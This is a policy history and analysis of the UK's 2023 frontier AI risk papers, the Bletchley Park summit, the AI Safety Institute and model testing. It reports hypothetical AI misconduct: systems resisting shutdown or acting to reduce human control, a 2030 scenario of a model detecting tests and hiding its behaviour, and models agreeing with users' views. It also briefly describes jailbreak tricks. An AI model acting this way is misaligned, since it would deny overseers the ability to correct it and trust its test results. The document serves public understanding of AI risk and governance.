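# From the UK's 2023 frontier AI risk papers to the Bletchley Declaration, the AI Safety Institute and voluntary model testing

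## Who did what between April and November 2023

In October 2023 the British government published a set of papers on the risks of frontier AI, its term for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. A week later it hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. By the end of the summit on 2 November, 28 countries and the European Union had agreed a joint statement, the Bletchley Declaration. The UK had also announced an AI Safety Institute, and a smaller group of governments had agreed with leading AI companies on a plan to test new models before release. Observers disagree about how much the papers influenced these three outcomes.

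### People and bodies

Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, initiated the summit. In May 2023 he met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, a UK Government press release of 7 June, described these as the three most advanced frontier laboratories. Michelle Donelan was his science secretary, in charge of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Chloe Smith held the post for part of the year, including the weeks in June when several of the key appointments and announcements were made.

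The Taskforce was a research team in Donelan's department, called the Foundation Model Taskforce until September and the Frontier AI Taskforce after that. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, reported jointly to Sunak and the science secretary. Hogarth was an investor and entrepreneur who had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture fund Plural, and had co-written the annual *State of AI* report since 2018. According to the UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he agreed when he took the job to sell his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models or safety tools for them. A foundation model is a general-purpose system that users can adapt to many tasks. Ollie Ilott, who came from Sunak's private office and had run the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team, directed the civil servants.

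Before Hogarth arrived, the department had very little expertise of its own. In his first progress report, the UK Government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), he wrote that he had found one frontier AI researcher among the department's roughly 1,500 civil servants. The researcher was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to come when Donelan recruited him in April. Hogarth wrote that Rajkumar had "materially influenced" much of what the UK was doing on frontier safety. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth called him the secretary of state's AI policy adviser.

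Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black were the prime minister's representatives for the summit and led the talks with other governments and with companies. Black was a senior civil servant. Clifford was a co-founder of Entrepreneur First, which backs new start-ups, and the chair of ARIA, a government agency that funds ambitious research. He also advised ministers on the Taskforce's development in the spring, while they looked for a chair, and became vice-chair of its advisory board in September. Ministers told Parliament that he would "unite the Taskforce's work with preparations for the Summit", according to the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023).

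That board had seven members at first. Three came from the national security side of government, including Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Two were AI researchers: Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the Université de Montréal, and Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's language model alignment team before co-founding the non-profit Alignment Research Center. The other two were Clifford and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. Bengio and Christiano also sat on the panel of eight outside experts who commented on a draft of the main risk paper, the UK Government's *Frontier AI* (2023). The paper carries a notice that it represents neither government policy nor the panel's views.

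The Government Office for Science, which advises the prime minister and cabinet on scientific evidence, worked separately from the Taskforce. It wrote one of the annexes, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), from desk research and interviews with more than 50 experts between April and September.

### The timeline

All the dates here fall in 2023.

- 24 April: Sunak and Donelan put an initial £100 million into the Taskforce, which the government had first announced in March. Its purpose was then largely economic. In the UK Government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers planned to spend the money on infrastructure and on AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months, and they presented safety chiefly as a way to win the trust that wide adoption needs.
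- 7 June: Sunak announced, on the day he met President Biden at the White House, that the UK would host a global summit on AI safety in the autumn.
- 18 June: The government named Hogarth as chair and gave the Taskforce safety research as its main work before the summit. AI companies promised it early or priority access to their models.
- 24 August: The government fixed the place and the dates, in a release that Bletchley Park also posted on its own site, and introduced Clifford and Black as its negotiators.
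- 4 September: Donelan opened formal talks with other countries and with frontier AI developers, and published five objectives for the summit. The first was a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI. Another was joint research, including research on how to evaluate what models can do.
- 7 September: The Taskforce took its new name, and Hogarth published the first of his progress reports. He measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience with frontier AI, and by that count the department had gone from 3 years to 50 in 11 weeks.
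- 25 September: Officials published the summit's scope. In the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), they confined it mainly to two kinds of risk: misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control, where people hand decisions to AI systems and cannot take them back or the systems act to reduce human control. They left misinformation, bias and mass automation largely to other forums.
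- 16 October: British officials had a draft of the Declaration by this date (the October draft) and circulated it to those attending. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, quoted from it three days later for Bloomberg.
- 25 October: This was the officials' target for the final wording of the Declaration, according to a separate document that Milligan and Deutsch described.
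- 26 October: Sunak gave a speech on AI and announced the Institute. His government released the risk papers alongside it, and the UK Government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* gives Thursday 26 October as the day of publication, although the web pages themselves bear the date of the 25th. There were three papers: the main discussion paper, the Government Office for Science's annex, and an assessment of security threats up to 2025 that drew on intelligence sources (Annex B). The UK Government added a further annex, on scenarios for 2030 (Annex C), to the same page in April 2025.
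- 27 October: Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) published their safety policies. On the same day the government published *Emerging Processes*, its own survey of good practice for companies.
- 30 October: Hogarth (2023), in *Frontier AI Taskforce*, his second progress report, put the research team at 150 years of experience and the number of partner organisations at 11. His staff had prepared ten-minute demonstrations of risks for the summit's first day.
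- 1 November: The countries at the summit agreed the Declaration.
- 2 November: Sunak closed the summit with the testing statement, a chair's statement on testing models before and after release. Bengio took on an international report on the state of AI science, and the government published the Institute's functions and scope.

Most of the documents in that list came out between 25 October and 2 November: the three risk papers, the speech, the company policies, the second progress report, the Declaration, the testing statement and the Institute's founding document. Between April and mid-October, the government had published press releases, one progress report, a list of objectives and a guide to the summit.

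The order in which these documents were published is weak evidence of which influenced which, because people had been working on them and sharing drafts for weeks or months. Sunak publicly proposed the expert report on AI science in the last week of October, but Milligan and Deutsch had already found the proposal in papers that accompanied the October draft. In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ministers described the company policies as a response to *Emerging Processes*, yet by the government's own account both came out on 27 October, so the companies must have known what the government wanted well before then. The Government Office for Science had finished its research by September, so officials could have used its findings in a draft of 16 October, before the paper was published, but they could also have written the draft without looking at the research. Only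 dated drafts, internal records and the testimony of those involved can show which happened.

### What it means to test a model

A frontier model in 2023 was usually a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. The UK Government's main risk paper described how developers build one in two stages. In pre-training, they have the model predict the next word across millions or billions of documents, starting from random guesses, and correct it as it goes. This stage uses the vast majority of the computing power and produces most of the model's core abilities. In fine-tuning, they train it further on smaller, carefully chosen data so that it behaves as they and their users want. The most capable models cost tens of millions of pounds to develop, which few organisations could afford.

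Which companies' models count as "frontier" depends on the term's exact definition and changes as the technology advances. When four large developers founded an industry body in July 2023, they reserved the term for models that *exceed* the most advanced existing ones. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that such a definition kept the companies' current products out of reach of regulation. The government's wording, "match or exceed", also covers the best models already on sale.

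An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, especially of abilities that could cause harm. Testers might choose a dangerous skill, such as finding weaknesses in software, write tasks that require it, run the model on them and score the results, often comparing them with how well people do without the model's help. ARC Evals, a non-profit that became one of the Taskforce's partners, had already tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release for what it called "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly whether a model could copy itself and keep running without human help.

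Red-teaming is less scripted than an evaluation. The name comes from military exercises in which one side plays the enemy. Testers attack the model as a hostile user would, for example by repeatedly rewording a request until the model gives an answer its developer trained it to withhold. If an evaluation shows that a model can help with a cyber attack, red-teaming can show how hard it is for an outsider to get that help.

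Pre-deployment testing means that someone outside the company does this work before the public can use the model. Hogarth argued for it because companies should not be "marking their own homework". In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Donelan (2023) added that developers' own safety research followed no common standard, and that only governments could run tests that touch on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. What testers can learn depends heavily on model access, meaning what the developer lets them use. Testers who have only the public version see the model with its safeguards on. With deeper access, they can fine-tune the model or study its internal workings, and learn more about what it could do if misused.

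According to the main risk paper, researchers and users often find abilities in a model that earlier evaluations missed. A better-worded prompt, a web browser or some extra training can bring these abilities out, at very little cost compared with the original training. A model that passes its tests in March may therefore be able to do more by June, even though nobody has rebuilt it. This is a practical reason to keep testing after release, and the testing statement covers testing both before and after release.

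### What the Declaration commits a state to

States make binding law between themselves mainly through treaties, which they sign and ratify, accepting duties that other parties can hold them to. The Bletchley Declaration, like most summit declarations, is a political text. It has no ratification procedure, date of entry into force or means of enforcement.

The UK Government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) placed no legal duty on governments to act. In it, the countries "affirm", "recognise", "welcome" and "encourage". The strongest verb is "resolve", which they use for cooperating more closely, supporting a network of scientific research on frontier AI safety and keeping up an international dialogue. They set no budget or deadline, though they look forward to another meeting in 2024. Governments will build their "respective" policies, collaborating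 "as appropriate" and recognising that approaches may differ with national circumstances and laws. Developers of frontier AI, which the countries said bear "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, were not parties to the declaration and took on no duty under it.

China, the United States and the European Union all agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The Declaration says that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". A government that agreed to this will find it awkward to argue the opposite at the next summit, and its own officials and critics can quote the text back at it. Fortune (2023) called the Declaration a "pretty good snapshot" of how the countries then understood AI's promises and risks, which is a fair description of a text meant to record common ground.

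The testing statement has a different status because it is the chair's account of what a session concluded. It also had fewer backers. In the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), Sunak named ten countries, the European Union and ten companies or company divisions, but not China. The countries committed to developing state-led evaluation and safety research "depending on their circumstances", while the companies agreed to support independent testing of the next iteration of their models, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Several participants said at the summit that such voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing, and the chair listed that question for later meetings.

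## What the October 2023 risk papers said

The UK government wrote *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), the main risk paper, as background for the delegates at Bletchley Park. The PDF edition is subtitled "A discussion paper on the need for further research into AI risk". The paper gathered evidence that frontier AI could do harm, acknowledged that some experts thought the risks overstated, and called for more research. It did not propose a law, a regulator or a testing body. Anything it contributed to the Declaration, the Institute or the testing statement came from particular passages and from the two annexes published with it.

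### Authorship and status

Donelan's department published the main paper without naming its drafters, so readers cannot tell whether Taskforce researchers, policy officials or both wrote a given passage.

Besides Bengio and Christiano, the panel of eight reviewers included Sara Hooker, Arvind Narayanan, William Isaac, Irene Solaiman, Alexander Babuta and John McDermid, who came from universities, AI companies and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research. The UK Government thanked all eight and added that they "only provided comments for consideration". It did not publish the comments, so it is unknown whether the reviewers agreed with the final text or whether officials acted on what they said.

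On the download page, the UK Government repeated that the paper did not represent government policy. In its launch press release, however, it announced that it had "officially" published a report on these risks for the first time, and Donelan claimed that the UK was the first country to summarise them formally. These descriptions are compatible, since a government can issue an official summary of evidence without endorsing any of its claims. The paper still carried less weight than a white paper, in which ministers state what they intend to do.

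### What models could do in 2023

Officials began with the benefits, such as faster drug discovery and better public services. They called a loss of trust in AI "the overarching risk", because the public would never enjoy those benefits if it distrusted the technology. Ministers had reasoned the same way in April, when they funded the Taskforce.

The UK Government then listed what the best models could already do, "with varying degrees of success and reliability". They could hold long conversations, write working code from plain instructions, translate, summarise long documents and score highly in many school and undergraduate exams. Management consultants, lawyers, wealth managers and call-centre staff were using them at work. Models could improve sharply from one to the next. GPT-3.5 scored below most people on calculus questions, while GPT-4, which OpenAI released months later, scored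 around the human median.

The models also had clear limitations. They regularly gave false answers with great confidence, which researchers call hallucination. They lost track during tasks with many steps, and they lacked the detailed knowledge of a particular company or project that most jobs require. Researchers disagreed about whether models reasoned or mostly recalled. Google's PaLM could explain jokes that nobody had told before. But scores fell when researchers reworded questions so that they no longer resembled the training text, and a model that had learned "A is B" often could not work out that B is A.

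Officials paid special attention to agents, meaning systems that take a series of actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. A model on its own only answers a request with text. To turn it into an agent, a programmer wraps it in software called a scaffold, which prompts the model to write a plan, has it carry out the plan one step at a time, and gives it tools such as a web browser. AutoGPT was the best-known example. The officials judged that the agents of 2023 "struggle to perform most tasks", getting stuck in loops, failing at crucial steps and being unable to correct themselves. When ARC Evals tested four agents that ran on GPT-4 and Claude, the agents were inconsistent at listing the top ten BBC news articles and failed to identify a company's recent hires. Agents could, however, find specific facts online, solve problems in the game Minecraft and help synthesise chemicals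 by looking up information and writing code for laboratory robots.

### Why officials expected fast progress

The UK Government attributed recent progress to compute, data and algorithms. Compute, the number of calculations that developers run, usually in training, had grown 55-million-fold over the previous decade. Developers were roughly tripling their spending on it every year, while the price of a given amount fell by about 30 per cent a year. Better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given result each year. Together these rates imply that effective compute was growing eight- or ninefold a year. Training datasets were growing by more than 50 per cent a year.

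Developers kept spending because they could predict the gains. Researchers had found "scaling laws", formulas that use the amount of compute and data in a model's training to predict how well it will guess the next word in a text. Next-word prediction has little value in itself, but models that do it better also tend to score better on average across many other tests. A company could therefore estimate before training a larger model that it would be better.

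Developers could not estimate before training what a new model would be better at. Performance on a specific real-world problem was much harder to forecast than average performance, and some abilities had seemed to appear suddenly once models passed a certain size. Officials noted that researchers disputed this last point, and that some argued the sudden jumps were an illusion. They still concluded that nobody could reliably predict which new abilities more compute would bring. Developers and governments can learn what such a model does only by testing it after training.

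People can improve a model at low cost after training, which added to the uncertainty. Asking a model to think "step by step", for example, improved its results in maths and logic. Officials also mentioned better scaffolds and teams of AI systems working together, which anyone with easy access to a trained model could try.

Officials expected AI to advance rapidly for several more years because progress came from several sources, and a problem with one was unlikely to stop the others. They were less sure about the period after 2030. One reported estimate put the cost of the compute used to train GPT-4 at $50 million. Officials calculated that if spending kept tripling every year for seven years, one training run would cost $150 billion. Exact tripling gives about $110 billion, but few companies could afford either sum. Developers would also need good data beyond what was readily available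 on the internet. But officials thought AI might speed up AI research itself, since models were already writing code and producing training data for researchers.

Officials were cautious about how far AI would advance. They cited some surveys of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a chance of more than 10 per cent that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2035. A footnote added that only 17 to 20 per cent of the people approached had replied, and that many other researchers, perhaps most, did not expect this within twenty years.

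### Cross-cutting risk factors

The UK Government described conditions that could make many AI risks worse. One was that developers could not make safeguards reliable. Users could often get past a model's refusals with simple tricks called jailbreaks, such as telling it to begin its answer with a yes. Developers also could not write a complex human goal directly into code. They instead trained models by rewarding outputs that people preferred, so a model could learn something slightly different from what the developers wanted.

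Officials also described testing as "ad-hoc", without established standards, scientific grounding or engineering best practice. Testers learned little from looking inside a model in 2023, because a large model consists of hundreds of billions of numbers that do not correspond neatly to ideas people would recognise. Researchers had explained only a small fraction of the behaviour of even much smaller models. Watching what a model does is easier, but testers cannot try every input, and a model may behave differently in situations they have not tested. Mathematical proofs, which engineers use to check some software, worked only for small changes in the input.

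Governments would also struggle to track where models were and who used them. A developer that releases a whole model to the public cannot take it back, and others can cheaply strip out its safety features. But officials said open release was essential for innovation and wider safety research. A company that lets customers use a model only through its own servers keeps more control, but competitors may still copy some of the model's abilities by training on its answers. Researchers had trained an open model, Alpaca, on GPT-3.5's responses, and it lacked GPT-3.5's safety features. Employees or hackers might also steal a model, and developers would need to spend much more on security to stop the best-resourced attackers.

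Standards bodies had only begun to write rules for AI safety. Officials wrote that there was "currently little government capacity" for outside checks of models before and after release, and that building a mature system would take more work. Their footnote cites a 2021 roadmap by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, another government body, so officials had known about the gap for about two years.

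The remaining two factors were economic. A company that causes harm with an unsafe model bears only part of the harm, much as a polluter does, so it has too little reason to spend on safety. Competition makes this worse, because a developer that commits to strict precautions may fall behind one that does not. High training costs also favoured a few large firms, whose lead might grow as they collected data from users and used AI to speed up their own work. Officials warned that such concentration could weaken competition and give the public less say over how companies used people's data. In a footnote they mentioned regulatory capture, in which companies gain too much influence over the rules that govern them.

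### Societal harms and misuse

The paper's first group of risks could arise without a malicious user or an AI escaping human control. The UK Government warned that cheap, realistic fakes could lead people to believe false things and doubt true ones. It was less certain about jobs. Economists thought that IT, finance and legal work were most exposed, but new roles might roughly offset the losses, as they had before 1980. On bias, officials explained that removing race or gender from the training data generally fails, because a model can infer them from names, places and other clues. They treated discrimination as a problem of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, which put a present-day harm in the same category as more speculative ones.

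The papers covered the misuse of AI for weapons, cyber attacks and deliberate disinformation. Models could already give some instruction on acquiring biological and chemical materials and help plan laboratory experiments. But practical barriers remained, current systems still had limited impact, and experts disagreed about how much AI would add to the danger. Officials also noted that nobody yet knew whether models helped an attacker more than a web search would, because studies had not controlled for that. Testers can find out with a fairly simple experiment in which one group uses a model and another uses only the internet.

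Officials were more confident about cyber attacks. Criminals were already using AI to write convincing scam messages and imitate voices, and skilled attackers were using it to save time, but current models gave limited help because they often invented answers. Officials expected attacks to grow in scale and speed. They thought defence might lag behind offence in the short term, but left open which side would benefit in the long run. On disinformation, they cited OpenAI's finding that people could tell GPT-3's text from human writing only about 52 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing.

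### Loss of control

Officials described two processes under this heading. In the first, people gradually hand decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper or do the job better. Businesses and public services come to depend on them, and taking back control becomes increasingly expensive. This could happen without any developer intending it. Officials compared it to climate change, because many people might see it happening and still fail to stop it.

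In the second process, AI systems themselves act to gain influence. The UK Government said that a system would need both the disposition and the ability to do this to pose a risk. The disposition could come from a person who gives a system a harmful goal, or it could arise by accident. Developers cannot yet guarantee that a model will pursue only the goals they intend, and many unintended goals would be easier to reach if people had less power to interfere. A capable system that consistently pursued such a goal might therefore reduce human control without anyone telling it to. Researchers had observed unintended goals in laboratory systems, but the rest of the argument concerned systems that did not yet exist.

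The evidence that AI could influence people was modest. A companion chatbot built on GPT-3 had quickly won its users' trust. Larger models were more likely than smaller ones to agree with the views a user expressed. In an online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a model that pushed an opinion, and they agreed with that opinion considerably more often in a survey afterwards. No system could yet copy itself and survive on its own online, though some could do some of the necessary tasks. Officials concluded that these abilities were not enough to pose significant risks.

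The papers also reported disagreement among experts at several points. Many experts thought loss of control over AI was very unlikely, and some thought worrying about it distracted from existing harms. Many others considered it a real possibility that could be permanent and catastrophic. It could become a catastrophe only if AI systems had some control over something like military or financial systems, and officials called this "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

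"Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI" concluded that the risks required further research whatever their likelihood. It also called for a shared understanding of the risks, which was Donelan's first objective for the summit, and for continued international work on safety. Both people who doubted the dangers and people who worried about them could accept the argument for research, because it did not depend on how likely the dangers were. For the same reason, it gave governments no guidance on how much money or effort to devote to each risk.

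### Annex A: future risks

Annex A is the most openly sourced of the UK Government papers. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) named 50 contributors. Seven worked at Google DeepMind, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and others worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The list also includes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, many British academics, and McDermid, who sat on the main paper's review panel. Officials from GCHQ, the Treasury and many other departments also contributed. GO-Science said the paper was not government policy and did not necessarily reflect any contributor's views.

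Despite the companies' involvement, GO-Science was sceptical of their public claims. Many of the experts who predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that matches people across most mental tasks, would arrive soon had a commercial interest in it, since claims about powerful technology attract investors and users. The experts GO-Science consulted gave estimates of its arrival that ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. GO-Science suggested that debating AGI might not be productive, because a model that beats people at some tasks and fails at others can still be dangerous.

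GO-Science wrote that there was insufficient evidence to rule out a threat of human extinction or comparable disaster from future frontier AI, and added that many experts considered it highly unlikely. It described three ways the threat might arise. A highly independent system might pursue a harmful goal and resist being switched off. One company might gain such a lead that many vital systems came to depend on its model, and the model might then fail. People might become irreversibly dependent on systems they did not understand. All three would require AI to control something important and existing protections to fail.

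GO-Science thought it inefficient for governments to concentrate on distant dangers at the expense of clear present ones. It expected the risks of future models to include more acute versions of today's, so work on present problems would probably be good preparation for some of them. It described the novel risks as highly uncertain. The annex was not a policy paper, but it listed possible measures, such as requiring developers to report large training runs and carry out safety assessments.

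### Annex B: the security assessment

The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* is shorter and reads like an intelligence report. Unnamed analysts assessed how generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, images or other content, would change security threats over about 18 months, excluding military uses. Their sources included published research, expert opinion and intelligence assessments, but they did not say which judgements rested on intelligence. The government advertised the use of intelligence in its press release, but did not say there or in the annex whether it had declassified anything.

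The analysts expressed likelihood with a "probability yardstick", which assigns a range of percentages to each term.

| Judgement to 2025 | Term | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Less skilled attackers gain abilities they previously lacked | Almost certain | 95–100% |
| Terrorists' dependence on physical supplies still hinders sophisticated attacks | Almost certain | 95–100% |
| Criminals adopt generative AI as quickly as the general population | Highly likely | 80–90% |
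| Governments lack full insight into companies' progress | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Physical security risks rise as AI enters more physical systems | Likely | 55–75% |
| AI speeds up some related technologies, such as quantum computing | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| AI fully automates computer hacking | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Open-source models become more capable than the best commercial ones | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |

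The lower terms are easy to misunderstand. "Unlikely" here meant a chance of roughly one in three that AI would fully automate hacking within a short period, although in everyday English the word may suggest a risk one can ignore.

The intelligence-based paper, *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025*, forecast that generative AI would amplify existing threats more than create new ones. It ranked digital crime, including fraud and child sexual abuse images, as the top threat, and expected damage to politics and public trust to become as significant by 2025. It did not assess loss of control, so it supported the misuse half of the summit's agenda, while the case for the loss-of-control half rested on the main paper and Annex A.

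### Annex C: the 2030 scenarios

Delegates at Bletchley Park could not have read Annex C, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024). It is dated January 2024, and the government added it to the papers' web page on 28 April 2025. But GO-Science had included shorter versions of the five scenarios in Annex A, so they were not new to delegates.

To build its scenarios, GO-Science chose five factors that were both important and hard to predict, and set two extremes for each. This gave 32 possible combinations, according to its later *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). Its staff discarded the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The published report scored each scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

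| Factor | AI Disappoints | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Unpredictable Advanced AI | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How capable AI is | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| How open access is | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| How safe systems are | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| How widely people use AI | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| How far countries cooperate | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

GO-Science made all five scenarios unpleasant so that officials could test policies against difficult futures. It left out new government action and any largely benign scenario. The scenarios are not forecasts, and their low scores for cooperation are not a prediction that summits would fail.

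GO-Science's "Knife's Edge" scenario is the most relevant to testing. A company launches a service it calls AGI, and the service passes the agreed checks. But evaluators cannot test everything it might do, and they suspect it may recognise a test and hide its behaviour. Governments therefore have an established testing system but cannot be confident in its results.

GO-Science admitted it had developed the scenarios quickly to feed into the summit and might have missed evidence. More than 70 experts contributed to the scenarios and Annex A combined. GO-Science also commissioned a small study of public opinion, in which participants ranked safety above making AI more capable and thought government and regulators should ensure that AI is safe.

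### Passages that could support a testing body

All three October papers contained points that could support the case for a government testing body. The most direct was the remark about little government capacity. The UK Government also reported that users often discovered abilities that testers had missed before release, and that companies had too little incentive to protect the public. Annex A added that outsiders knew less about new models than developers did, that developers tended to run the most extensive evaluations, and that outside experts did not generally review the methods. Annex B predicted that governments would remain poorly informed about companies' progress.

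The official would have had to supply the rest of the argument, because one could accept all of these points and still prefer private auditors, compulsory reporting or a regulator with power to block a release. The point about incentives best supports having a regulator, since a company with too little reason to spend on safety may also have too little reason to cooperate with voluntary tests. On outside assurance, officials cited a roadmap for an "ecosystem", which suggests a market of many assessors more than a single public laboratory.

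Other passages count against relying on tests at all. If testers cannot try every input, have no agreed measures and face models that improve after release, a government evaluation may reveal some dangers but cannot certify that a model is safe. These limits are also a good reason to fund research into better tests. On this reading, the papers support a research institute more strongly than an inspectorate.

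### What had changed by 2026

Many of these papers' statements about models are now out of date, most clearly the statement that agents struggled with most tasks. According to GO-Science, AI systems in June 2026 already operated with high autonomy and surpassed experts in certain fields. It cited measurements by METR, the non-profit formerly known as ARC Evals, showing that the longest software tasks leading models could complete about half the time had grown from roughly four minutes in the days of GPT-4 to 12 hours by February 2026. GO-Science cautioned that success at software tasks half the time does not imply the same independence in other work, but even so, the description of agents no longer holds in the sense officials meant in 2023.

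The judgement that models gave attackers only limited help did not last either. GO-Science wrote that AI systems had crossed critical risk thresholds in 2025, citing an Anthropic press release about severe misuse. A developer's own announcement is weaker evidence than an outside test, though a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate its product's danger to the public.

GO-Science also misjudged which companies would matter. In Annex A, it named Amazon and Apple as companies that might reach the frontier within 18 months. In its 2026 update, it singled out DeepSeek, a Chinese firm whose January 2025 model cost a fraction of what Western competitors spent on training, and wrote that America's uncontested lead had ended.

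The general expectation of rapid progress held up better than these particular claims. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of research on more than 30 systems, described "an extraordinary pace of development". By 2026, the 2023 scenario "AI Disappoints", in which people still had to supervise most AI work closely in 2030, already looked too pessimistic about the technology. GO-Science replaced all five scenarios that year, and even in the mildest of the new ones AI outperforms people at a minority of mental tasks.

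GO-Science's language about the worst outcomes also became stronger. In 2023 it said only that there was insufficient evidence to rule out an existential threat. By 2026 one of its key findings was that AI could cause serious and "potentially even existential" harm unless governments intervened. It said that neither report was a statement of policy. Its view on testing had barely changed, and it still expected the performance and safety of AI systems to become harder to evaluate as the systems became more capable.

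## Three accounts of what the papers and progress reports achieved

Writers and officials give three accounts of how Britain reached the Declaration, the Institute and the testing statement. In the first, evidence of risk gathered by the government persuaded ministers, companies and other countries to act. In the second, Sunak and the companies had settled the main points months earlier, and the papers explained those choices. In the third, a group of experts with similar beliefs shaped the papers, the Taskforce and the summit. The accounts can overlap, and one may fit the Institute while another fits the Declaration.

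### Evidence led to policy

The Taskforce's chair made the most direct claim, three months after the summit. In *Third progress report*, Hogarth (2024) wrote that he and his colleagues had wanted to ground the summit's discussion in evidence. They opened the summit with demonstrations of AI risks, and just beforehand the government took the "unusual decision" to publish a discussion paper that included previously classified information. He wrote that this "led to 2 important outcomes": nine leading companies agreed to work with governments to test their next models before and after release, and Sunak and Donelan decided to put the Taskforce on a longer-term basis, with a larger mission, as the Institute.

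Hogarth did not claim that the evidence produced the Declaration. He credited that to the summit as a whole.

His argument rests on the Taskforce's competence as well as on the content of the papers. He wrote that the Taskforce wanted to show that government could "build the technical capability to evaluate these systems". If the Taskforce could not hire people who understood the models, companies would have good reason to refuse its tests and ministers would have good reason not to extend it. By February 2024 the Institute had 23 technical researchers and had begun testing models before release. By May it had more than 30, according to that month's progress report, in which Hogarth put building "state capacity" first among the year's achievements.

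Some people in the industry also praised the team's competence. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. He said he would once have expected a government testing body to go "extraordinarily wrong", but found that this one worked as fast as a start-up. Clark was describing the Institute in 2024, so his remark helps explain why Anthropic kept cooperating more than why it agreed to testing in November 2023.

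Hogarth's account also explains why people who disagreed about AI's dangers could support the Institute. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, complained of "wild speculations" in the field and hoped the Institute would supply hard data. Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman, the heads of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, also welcomed it. Both had signed a public statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

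In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given on 26 October, Sunak (2023) called publishing the risks a "highly unusual step" and said that he owed the public honesty about the dangers. He told people not to lose sleep over the most extreme risk, losing control of AI, and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. But he said that leaders had a responsibility to act, because the consequences would be very serious if it did happen and many of the biggest developers were themselves warning about it.

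Sunak then connected this uncertainty to each of his policies. He argued that only the developers were testing their models, that they did not always understand what the models might become able to do, and that they were competing to build the best ones quickly. Only governments could properly assess risks to national security. He asked how he could write laws for something that nobody yet fully understood, and offered an institute to study it instead. He also argued that countries needed a shared understanding of the risks to work together on them, so he would push for the Declaration as a first international statement of what they were.

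Officials had intended this sequence from early on. The Taskforce's 2023 recruitment call, quoted in the forum post *Update on the UK AI Taskforce & upcoming AI Safety Summit*, asked for people to develop "risk assessments that can inform policy". In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK Government's founding document for the Institute, ministers wrote that the first step was to better understand capabilities and risks, and that this understanding would then inform regulation.

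Some outside observers also credit Britain for this work. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, praises the government for setting out provisional areas of risk and building political consensus around them. Because it credits the UK's diplomacy in general, it is weaker evidence that the papers themselves persuaded anyone.

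### The decisions came first

British policy changed direction in the spring of 2023, well before the papers came out. According to Ritchie and colleagues, ministers wrote in a March white paper that it would be "premature" to take specific regulatory action on foundation models, for fear of stifling innovation. By the end of June, Sunak had announced a safety summit and his government had turned the Taskforce towards safety research.

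The Downing Street meeting took place between those two points. Ritchie and colleagues write that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic discussed the severity of existential risk with Sunak and argued that the UK could lead an international summit. A House of Lords committee had already suggested a global summit in London by the end of 2019. Ritchie and colleagues do not mention the October papers in their history of the summit, the Institute and the testing agreement.

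According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak also got all three companies at the meeting to agree that the Taskforce could test their latest models before release. TIME reports, citing two people with knowledge of the meeting, that he asked the three why they had signed the statement on extinction. This is hard to reconcile with the dates, because TIME puts the meeting about three weeks before a speech Sunak gave on 12 June, and the statement came out on 30 May. He could have asked about it only if he knew of it in advance.

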